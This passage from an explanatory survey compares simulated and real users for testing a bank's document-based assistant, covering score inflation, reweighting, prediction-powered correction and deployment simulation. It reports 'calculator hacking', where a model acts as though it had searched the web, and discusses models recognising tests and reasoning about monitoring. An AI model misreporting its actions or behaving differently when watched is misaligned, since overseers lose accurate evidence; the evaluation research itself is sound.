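| Gemma 3 with persona | 5.2 | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini with persona | 6.3 | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
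| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The prompted models all wrote at least twice as much as real users and gave much more praise. The real users talked to older chatbots, which may have given them less to praise. But Wang and colleagues found a large gap in praise even though both of their groups used assistants from the same period.

The prompted users already revealed too much about their relationships, past and plans, and personas made them less realistic by giving them more to reveal. GPT-5.2 wrote three times as much with a persona as without one. A simulated bank customer might explain that she is flying to Lisbon for her sister's wedding, when a real one would just ask about the fee. The extra detail could help the assistant interpret an ambiguous question, or it could add irrelevant words to the search query.

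Although the prompted users were too polished in other ways, GPT-5.2 made about as many language errors as real users, perhaps because the prompt mentioned that people make typos. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 had the same prompt but made less than a third as many errors.

### How users react to mistakes

The largest comparison of how people and models behave as users of an assistant comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses software tools to look up orders and change bookings for customers of an online shop and an airline. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

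In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A person playing the customer gave only a name and postcode, had to identify themselves again after an authentication error, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order and the form of refund, thanked the agent, and finished in three turns.

In another task, the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation. The person repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right one, then told the agent to add bags to the reservation anyway.

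These habits also appear in the overall figures:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "let's try my email instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A program counted these by matching words and phrases in all of the users' messages, not just those that followed a mistake, so the counts can't show how often users give way after a mistake. Zhou, Sun and colleagues chose the two examples to illustrate the difference.

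Simulated users who cooperate too much would seriously weaken a live factuality test. If the assistant says that cash withdrawals abroad are free, a customer who remembers paying £1.50 last summer will probably object, and the assistant then has to check the page again or defend its mistake. If a simulated customer thanks the assistant and moves on, the test doesn't show how it handles an objection.

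### When users stop

There is less evidence about when simulated users end a conversation, partly because experiments often restrict when they can. In realsim, the simulated users had to continue until the fourth turn and couldn't go beyond the tenth. Within those limits, UserLM-8b's average conversation length was close to that of real users, but it matched the spread of lengths less well than three of the six prompted simulators.

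When a simulated user stops also depends on how much it writes in each message. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated users of maths tutors and writing assistants. With the tutors, people wrote about 16 words per message and took 7.8 turns on average. GPT-4o, when told to think before writing, took a similar 7.3 turns but wrote 90 words per message. When it was told how long to make its messages, they fell to 21 words, but the conversations then lasted 9.7 turns. A developer who corrects message length should therefore check the number of turns again.

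A simulated customer who stops too early can make an assistant look better than it is, because later questions are harder for the search and earlier mistakes can lead to further errors. A simulator that never gives up is also unrealistic, because some real customers will close the chat after one bad answer and phone the bank.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their comparisons in the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulator matches people. It is the average of six scores. The first four cover communication style, how much information the user gives, how the user handles uncertainty, and reactions to errors. They come from counts like the ones for GPT-4o, and each count gets a score for how well it matches the human one:

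score = 100 × 2 × (the smaller value) / (the sum of the two values)

For polite wording, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) ≈ 48. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated users and with real users at each level of task difficulty. The sixth compares the two groups' ratings of the agent.

The researchers also compared groups of people with one another to see how high a realistic score could be:

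| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Uncertainty and clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **62.0** |

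DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest score of the 31 simulators. It lost most of its points on style and on its ratings of the agent. Those parts may matter less for the bank than how much information a customer gives. The index weights all six parts equally, so a developer should look at the scores for the parts that affect their own test.

More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while the far more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Instructions to behave more like a person didn't reliably help either. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but it sounded unsure about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

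### Do simulated users inflate scores?

The agent completed 63.6% of the τ-bench tasks when people played the customers. With most of the general-purpose simulators it completed more, up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which customers supply everything the agent needs and rarely make trouble. With the four simulators built specifically to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with people. The researchers think this is because these simulators struggled to follow the complicated instructions, not because they were more realistic.

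The benchmark counts a conversation as a success if the agent left the company's database in exactly the right state and gave the required information. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures, so the higher scores with simulators don't mean that customers would be less satisfied by the same amount.

Simulated users also give higher ratings than people do. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher by 18% of the scale. In the planning conversations, simulated users gave the assistant full marks for detail 99.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for people. In a bank that uses a simulated customer, a separate judge with access to the documents should do the grading.

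Simulated users don't always inflate the agent's success rate, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 of the shop's tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded with a simulated user, then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete them with the same agent. On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed every time with the simulated user, but it succeeded in 30.8% of American participants' attempts. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0% of American participants' attempts.

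Part of this pattern comes from sorting the tasks by the results of five simulated runs each. Some tasks will land in the hardest group through bad luck and look easier when retried. For the same reason, some of the easier tasks will look harder the second time.

An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's average success on all of the shop's tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two equally good assistants could therefore appear to differ by about nine points if they were tested with different simulated users.

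A single simulated user also can't represent everyone. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results matched the second group's less closely. A bank could get good average results while serving some of its customers badly.

These customer-service results all come from tasks in which the agent uses tools to change orders and bookings, so applying them to questions about documents is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for how much information users give, since a complete question should help a search just as an order number helps an agent find an order. It is less clear that politeness or praise would affect whether an answer is faithful.

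### Closer evidence from document search

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied simulated users who search a large collection of web pages through conversation. The human messages averaged 12.8 words and often relied on earlier turns. Messages from a prompted model playing the same user averaged 37.5 words.

The researchers ran a keyword search with the human and simulated messages for the same turns. They scored the results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. On 116 turns from the 2024 test, the human messages scored 0.016 and the simulated ones scored 0.136 higher. Searches with the human message found nothing relevant for 86% of those turns, but in 57% of these cases, searches with the simulated message did. On 41 turns from the 2023 test, where the human messages worked better than in 2024, the researchers detected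 no difference between the two.

A developer who saw only the simulated score might conclude that the search was working when people would find almost nothing. The score was still inflated by 0.087 when the prompt asked for brief messages, so the simulated messages must also have contained more searchable words. When Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a small model on human messages, the remaining difference of 0.014 was small enough to be due to chance.

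The gap is probably smaller for an assistant that rewrites follow-up questions before searching, because rewriting restores much of what a short message leaves out. The benchmark's organisers wrote the human messages, so these may differ from what customers with real problems would write.

The prompted user also gave feedback and asked for clarification more often than people did, and refined its requests less often. The total variation distance between their distributions of message types was 34 or 46, depending on which model labelled the messages.

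The simulator still ranked search systems in roughly the right order, with a Kendall's τ between 0.66 and 0.91 over three years of tests. But the ranking came from a model's judgements of which passages were relevant, and it was just as good when the simulated user had no persona. A test can therefore rank search systems well even if its simulated user behaves nothing like a person, and still greatly overstate how well they work.

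### Why UserLM-8b does well in one study and badly in another

UserLM-8b was closest to real users on most measures in realsim, but it scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. What the model had to do helps explain the difference.

In realsim, the model received a one-line task and had to sound like someone using a chatbot. It had an advantage because it was trained on one of the two collections of logs that supplied the real dialogues. The experiment also restricted its messages to between 3 and 25 words, as the model's developers recommend, so their brevity is partly due to that limit.

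The τ-bench tasks instead required it to play a particular customer, with a name, order details and instructions about what to request. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it used 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Imitating the way people write to chatbots doesn't teach a model to follow a complicated script. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which also tests simulated users on such tasks, scores only whether they follow their instructions and treats human realism as separate.

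The measures differ too. A third of the User-Sim Index depends on the agent's success rate and on ratings of the agent, and realsim includes neither. The results do agree on one point: UserLM-8b had the third-highest score of the 31 simulators for reactions to errors, which fits its realistic feedback in realsim.

The bank needs a model that can both write natural messages and stay in role. UserLM-8b might write a convincing "card fees abroad?", but the 200 planned conversations also include customers who believe the fee no longer exists and customers who dispute a correct answer. A model that doesn't stay in role would spoil those conversations.

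### The case for simulated users

*SimulatorArena* gives the strongest evidence that a simulated user can be good enough. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. In about half, the assistant tutored the person through a maths problem they had chosen, and in the rest it helped them write an email, blog post or story. Participants rated the assistant after each conversation.

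GPT-4o then played the same users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants. The simplest simulated users received only the task. Others also received a profile that a model had written from the real conversation, including how thoroughly the person answered questions and how often they asked for clarification.

The researchers grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 average ratings for each task. The best profiles raised the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a human one.

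These correlations are high enough to be useful for averages over many conversations. For individual conversations, they were only about 0.36 and 0.33, so a simulated user can't predict whether a particular person will be happy. The correlations for ranking the nine assistants varied a good deal:

| Simulated user | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| With the best profile for the task | 0.88 | 0.37 |

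The tutors differed clearly in quality, and even the simulated user without a profile ranked them in nearly the right order. For writing, people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, so there was little difference to rank them by. A bank choosing between two good assistants is more likely to face a small difference like this.

Profiles may also be less important than the main result suggests. In the writing task, telling GPT-4o only how long the real user's messages were gave a correlation of 0.71, as high as the full profile. Both methods require real conversations to copy from, which a developer testing a new assistant may not have. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes the two tasks as narrow, and neither involves answering from documents. The ratings are also of how helpful the assistant was, and Katsis and colleagues found with MTRAG that people's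 preferences can have little to do with faithfulness.

### Faults that the usual checks miss

A developer checking a simulated user has to decide which measure to trust. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the measures by deliberately damaging a simulated user in ten ways, such as changing its goal or making it stop early, reveal every requirement at the start or approve broken work. A measure should score the damaged user lower than the original.

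Three sets of measures from earlier studies, including one adapted from *SimulatorArena*, each detected only five or six of the ten faults. None of the three detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users told to approve broken work. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built a set that detected all ten faults, but they had designed it with these kinds of failure in mind, so it may do less well on others.

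Their results also show that total variation distance misses what users are responding to, because it only compares how often they praise or complain. A simulated customer who thanked the assistant for wrong answers and complained about right ones could have a distance of 0. So the developer also has to read individual conversations to check that each customer pursued the planned goal and had good reason to accept or reject the answer.

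The researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. No simulator was best at everything. The *SimulatorArena* simulator agreed most closely with the reference ranking of agents. Another, which the researchers had built from profiles of the real users, better matched both the users' overall behaviour and each user's goals and habits. A bank that only wants to choose between assistants might reasonably prefer the *SimulatorArena* simulator, but the profile-based one is more useful for finding out how an assistant will fail with customers.

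## Bringing a generated corpus closer to real use

Simulated users write too much, ask about the wrong things in the wrong proportions, and accept answers too easily. A developer can reduce each of these faults, but the stronger remedies need more real data:

| Remedy | Real data needed | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for short, vague or mistyped messages | None | Length and polish | Choice of subjects, and reactions to the assistant |
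| Reweighting by real demand | Counts of question types | The mix of questions | Differences within each type |
| Correcting the score with a real sample | A few hundred questions | The overall estimate | A wide margin of error |
| Continuing real conversations | Thousands of conversations | Everything before the scored reply | Whatever would have followed that reply |
| Training a user model | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of conversations | Style and behaviour over several turns | Facts that the simulated user leaves out |

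### Asking for shorter and messier messages

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told a model in its prompt that users make typos, avoid typing and give information a little at a time, but that it should not overdo these habits. An AI detector gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average 3% chance of being human, compared with 90% for messages from real people.

Newer models do only slightly better. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave six models similar instructions. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, fooled at least one of three detectors in 10.2% of its conversations. Prompted models also put too much in their first messages. Real users' first messages contained 56% of what they wanted to tell the assistant, while those of two prompted models contained 70% to 77%.

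A detector may react to punctuation that doesn't affect search, so failing this test isn't serious in itself. Length and early detail matter more because they help search. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that asking for brief messages removed only about a third of the inflation in search scores.

A program can enforce a length limit more reliably than a prompt can, by discarding messages that exceed it and requesting new ones. The limit should vary between conversations, since some real customers write longer messages than others.

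Shortening a question can also change its correct answer. If "What does a cash withdrawal abroad cost on a Plus account?" becomes "cash abroad fee?", the question no longer specifies the account, but the reference answer still covers only Plus. The developer should therefore recheck the reference answers after shortening the questions.

### Giving each type of question its real weight

A bank that knows roughly what its customers ask can correct the mix of questions without using any of their messages. Call-centre staff could simply count how many enquiries fall into each type. Suppose the results are:

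| Type of question | Assistant's accuracy | Share of generated questions | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page has the answer | 95% | 80% | 35% |
| The answer needs several pages | 80% | 15% | 35% |
| The documents don't answer it | 55% | 5% | 30% |

If *aₖ* is the accuracy on type *k* and *pₖ* is that type's share of real questions, then

reweighted score = Σ *pₖ* × *aₖ*

With the generated shares, the assistant's answers score 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 90.8%. With the real shares, the same answers score 77.8%.

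The cost is precision, because a few questions now count for a lot. If *qₖ* is the share of type *k* in a test of *n* questions, then

effective number of questions = *n* / Σ (*pₖ*² / *qₖ*)

For 1,000 questions, the sum is 2.77 and the effective number is about 361. The formula assumes that results vary equally within every type. In this example they vary most in the rarest type, so the loss is larger than the formula gives, and the 95% margin of error is 4.7 points. A bank can avoid most of this loss by generating more of the rare questions. With equal numbers of all three types, 1,000 questions would count as about 995.

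Reweighting depends on two assumptions, which *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds into its version of the method. One is that every type that occurs in real use also occurs in the test. Reweighting could not have helped with the half of the Warsaw students' questions that had no usable page, because the generated set contained no questions like them.

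The system must also do equally well on real and generated questions of the same type, which is much harder to ensure. If customers' short wording lowers accuracy by 10 points in every type, the true score is 67.8%, but the reweighted score is still 77.8%. Splitting the types further, for example by message length, would reveal some of this difference but leave fewer questions in each group.

### Correcting the estimate with a small real sample

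A few hundred real questions can be used to correct the score itself. The best-known method, prediction-powered inference, was designed to correct a cheap but biased grader. Suppose a model judge accepts 90% of the assistant's replies to 2,000 real questions. People check the assistant's replies to another 200 questions from the same period and accept 84%, while the judge accepts 91% of the same replies. The judge overestimates the acceptance rate by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 83%.

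*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the large set) + (people's average on the small set − λ × judge's average on the small set)

The number λ sets how much the estimate depends on the judge. When λ is 0, the estimate doesn't use the large set, and when λ is 1, it is the 83% in the example. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, even if the judge is biased.

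However, the questions in both sets must come from the same source, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explicitly states. The method corrects the grading but does not correct for unrealistic questions. *PERRY* (2025), which deals with a similar problem outside language models, notes that generating the cases as well as their labels requires a different method.

Subtracting the gap between the generated and real scores from the generated score just gives back the real score, so the generated questions add no information. For example, if the assistant gets 90% of the generated questions right and 78% of 200 real ones, the gap is 12 points, and subtracting it from 90% gives 78% again.

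They can add something if each one has a real counterpart. The bank could record the page and question type for 2,200 real questions but keep the wording of only 200 chosen at random. The generator then writes a twin for every one of the 2,200, using the same page and type. Suppose the results for the 200 complete pairs are:

| | Twin answered correctly | Twin answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Real question answered correctly | 152 | 4 |
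| Real question answered wrongly | 28 | 16 |

The assistant gets 78% of these real questions right and 90% of their twins. If it gets 88% of the other 2,000 twins right and λ is 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 × 88 + (78 − 0.6 × 90) = 76.8%.

The margin of error falls only from 5.7 points to 5.2, about what the bank would get from 250 real questions alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this 250 the effective sample size. In this invented example, the 2,000 generated questions add about as much precision as 50 real ones, because a correct answer to a twin only weakly predicts a correct answer to a customer. The gain would be larger if the twins were better predictors.

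The bank can also estimate the gap from an older assistant's scores. If that assistant scored 90% on generated questions and 78% with customers, and a new one scores 93% on the generated questions, subtracting the same 12 points gives a rough forecast of 81% with customers. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) develops a related idea, using earlier tasks to estimate the gap on a new one. But a single older assistant is weak evidence, and a new assistant that handles vague questions better would have a smaller gap.

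Human labels on the old assistant's replies may not be enough to correct a judge that grades the new one. *OTROPE* (2026) shows that the usual correction becomes biased when the labelled replies differ from those of the model under evaluation, and reweights the labelled replies by meaning to reduce the bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar failure when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled replies and the evaluated ones. Very small labelled samples also make the stated margins of error unreliable. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026), every method's intervals contained the true value less often than they should have when there were few labels.

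### Continuing real conversations

If the bank already runs an assistant, it can take the user's messages from its logs instead of simulating them. OpenAI uses a method of this kind, called deployment simulation, to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep everything up to each one.
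2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Grade the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
4. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where a comparison was possible, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual tests, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted 7 of the 13 correctly (54%).

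The forecasts were less accurate about size, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no more accurate overall. Among the 11 categories that changed a lot, it was closer in 8.

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The bank should therefore run its tests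 with the same search, instructions and settings that customers get.

The experiment provides little evidence about faithfulness to documents because it measured rates of misbehaviour and excluded conversations with file attachments, which are among the most relevant ones here. To adapt the method, the bank would have to attach its documents to each conversation, run the search again, and have someone check the claims in each reply against the passages.

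Those documents should be the versions in use on the date of the conversation. If the overseas fee has risen since then, the old assistant's replies will contain the old fee, and the new assistant will seem to contradict them. The bank can restore the old page or leave the conversation out. If it wants to know how the assistant handles a changed fee, it should test that separately.

Tests that use real prefixes still end at the scored reply, so they can't show whether the customer would have objected to it. OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts, but it was counting misbehaviour and did not check whether an assistant corrects a mistake after a complaint.

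### Whether the system recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, for example by checking the passages more carefully than it would for a customer.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate replies in three settings, then asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation came from ordinary use or a test:

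| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| New replies to real prefixes | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

The last column gives the share in which the model considered, in its reasoning, how someone would monitor or grade it. Real prefixes looked almost the same as ordinary use on both measures. This is good evidence that real prefixes reduce evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show how much that awareness changes the answers.

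The traditional tests were also easy to spot. They included competition mathematics, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, and the detector relied on clues such as exam-style questions. A generated conversation about card fees might look much more natural. The bank can check this by mixing generated and real conversations and asking the model behind its assistant to classify them. A high detection rate wouldn't prove that the model noticed it was being tested during the test, because a model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it otherwise.

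### Public conversations as a substitute

Developers without their own chat logs can use public ones. WildChat is a collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick which of two models would misbehave less was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

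The public conversations worked much less well for the kinds of misbehaviour closest to factuality. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times as large in six categories, including fabricated facts, that were linked to tool use and longer tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

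Their comparison with generated conversations is more encouraging. They ranked 11 models by how often a judge found a fault in replies to WildChat prompts. This ranking put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order as published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations that test for serious misbehaviour. Generated and real conversations can therefore produce similar rankings, at least when the models differ as much as these did. Scores on both followed a similar trend over successive releases, which makes these models easier to rank than two current assistants.

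For the bank, WildChat is more useful as a source of style than of questions. It can show how people phrase a follow-up, but almost none of its users will have asked about this bank's Plus account.

### Training a model to write the user's side

The same public conversations can train a simulated user. Naous and colleagues built one, UserLM-8b, from WildChat's 478,498 English conversations. They removed near-duplicates, including copies of one prompt template that appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. They trained the model on 343,951 of the 384,336 conversations that remained, and no person's conversations appeared in both the training and test data.

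For each conversation, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted without giving the details. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. It learned to write the opening message from the summary, write each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and produce an end marker after the final reply. A conversation with *K* turns therefore supplied *K* + 1 training examples.

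They started from a base model not yet trained as an assistant, because versions that started from assistant models predicted real messages less well. They also report that better assistants make worse simulated users. In one test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's multiple-choice question and asked for help. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer 61% of the time, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

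The evidence for a general rule is weak, though. It comes mainly from two pairs of models, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three of the six reported measures. Gul and colleagues later found that GPT-5.6 Sol sounded more natural than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. A safer conclusion is that being a good assistant doesn't make a model a good simulated user.

### Does a harder test mean a more realistic one?

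Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and coding problems to GPT-4o. It solved 74.6% of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers see the lower figure as a more realistic estimate, but they had no human users to compare it with. The results for each subject suggest another explanation:

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
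|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: needed facts given | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Mathematics: problems solved | 85% | 46% |
| Coding: facts given | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Coding: problems solved | 70% | 63% |

UserLM-8b left out almost a quarter of the facts in the mathematics problems. Every fact was necessary, and no assistant can reliably solve a problem with a missing number. In coding, where the two simulated users gave about the same amount of information, the fall was only 7 points. Mathematics made up about a third of the problems but accounted for roughly 70% of the overall fall.

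Real users leave out details too, but they usually notice when the answer doesn't fit and add what was missing. If a simulated customer never mentions having a Plus account, the assistant may correctly give the standard charge and still be marked wrong. Before marking an answer wrong, the developer should check that the customer supplied every fact the reference answer depends on.

Gul and colleagues trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, to avoid such omissions. They continued training on simulated conversations and rewarded the model for conveying the user's whole request, ending the conversation at the right time and sounding human. A small classifier, trained to tell real users from simulated ones, scored how human the model sounded. They retrained this classifier every 25 steps because the model soon learned to fool a fixed one by keeping its messages within a narrow range of lengths.

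They called a conversation valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the request, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and fooled at least one of three detectors:

| User | Share of request conveyed | Fooled a detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |

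Fooling one detector out of three is a lenient standard. A classifier trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 conversations gave them an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 96% for real conversations.

UserLM-2.0 is cheap enough to generate many conversations and keep only the valid ones, but this filtering would remove a larger share of the difficult ones. The model produced valid conversations 91% of the time when the request had one part and only 13% when it had seven.

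### Learning from a company's own customers

WildChat users aren't bank customers, and realsim showed that UserLM-8b misses some of the ways behaviour varies between subjects. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead trained on a company's own records of 8,040 customer-service conversations from a mobile app, in which customers talked to businesses such as clinics and car dealers. It tracked one outcome, whether the customer left contact details.

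The model, also called TRACER, first learned to imitate customers' messages and to estimate their interest at each turn. It then talked to a fixed assistant and earned rewards when its interest rose and fell as the real customer's had. The comparison allowed for differences in pace, so a simulated customer could take an extra turn to reach the same decision.

In the test conversations, 51.2% of real customers left their contact details. TRACER did so in 50.5% of its conversations, compared with 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79.7% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. A version of TRACER that stopped after the first stage of training did so in only 12.2%. When people saw a real conversation beside one from TRACER, they identified the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

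TRACER also ranked seven assistants in nearly the same order as people playing customers did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.955. But the ranking was based on how often customers left their details, which has little to do with whether an assistant's answers were true. An assistant could rank well by promising a discount that doesn't exist. The bank would need to train on a more relevant outcome, such as whether customers questioned a wrong fee, and would need logs with enough wrong answers to learn from.

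### Privacy and the age of logs

Any remedy that uses customers' messages must protect their privacy. OpenAI used conversations only from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed identifying details before the analysis and published only totals. It also left out temporary chats and business accounts, so its results best describe the remaining conversations. A bank that follows the same rules may lose messages about the most sensitive problems from its sample, so it should check which types of question become rarer there.

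Chen, Pan and colleagues deleted names, contact details and specific addresses or replaced them with placeholders. Invented but realistic details are often better, because a message full of placeholders looks artificial. The replacements must not change the right answer, as replacing 17 with 35 would if eligibility for an account depends on age.

A trained user model may also repeat private information from its training data, as Gul and colleagues warn. Removing names doesn't eliminate this risk if a customer's circumstances are unusual enough to identify them. A bank may therefore prefer to keep only counts of question types and message lengths, even though these do less to make the generated conversations resemble real ones.

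Logs also become less representative with age. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural changes in users' prompts were associated with worse performance after release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's release than between consecutive releases. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

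The most recent month of messages may be a poor sample for a bank, because questions about card fees abroad probably peak before the summer holidays. The bank could use recent messages as a guide to style and a full year's counts to set the mix of subjects. When a page changes, someone has to recheck every reference answer and earlier reply that relies on it.

### An acceptance procedure

Before relying on a generated test, the bank should compare it with real conversations that were not used to make it. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) propose two criteria for replacing one simulated user with another. The rankings of the tested systems under the two simulated users should correlate at 0.95 or higher, and no system's score should change detectably. They ran the original test twice to see how much the results varied by chance.

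A prompted GPT-5.1 met the first criterion but raised every system's score, which a check of the ranking alone would have missed. Meeting both criteria doesn't show that the conversations are realistic, because the original test also used a simulated user. The correlation threshold is stricter when there are fewer systems. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.993 with 12 systems, but 0.90 with five, which is below the threshold.

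The real sample needs to include the situations that matter most. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared its simulated mental-health patients with 50 real conversations and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, while 160 of the benchmark's 200 cases involve risks such as suicide or domestic violence. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether those cases were realistic.

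For the bank, a workable procedure would be:

1. Set aside about 200 recent real conversations, chosen at random, and add extra ones for rare but costly problems. Keep the extra ones out of the overall average, or weight them down.
2. Compare message lengths, question types and the share of unanswerable questions. Then train a small classifier to separate real from generated user messages, and read the ones it finds easiest to identify. Gul and colleagues found that prompted model judges were poor guides to naturalness.
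3. Run several assistants on both sets, including one deliberately weakened version, such as an assistant that receives only one passage. Run each set twice to measure chance variation.
4. Use the generated test to compare assistants only if it agrees with the real conversations wherever those show a clear difference. Use its scores as estimates of real performance only if the gap is small enough for the decision, allowing for the margin of error. Set both limits before seeing the results.
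5. After launch, check a new random sample of replies by hand and compare the result with the forecast. Repeat the procedure when the documents, the generator or the assistant changes substantially.

If the bank needs to know whether its assistant is right 80% or 82% of the time, 200 real conversations won't be enough.
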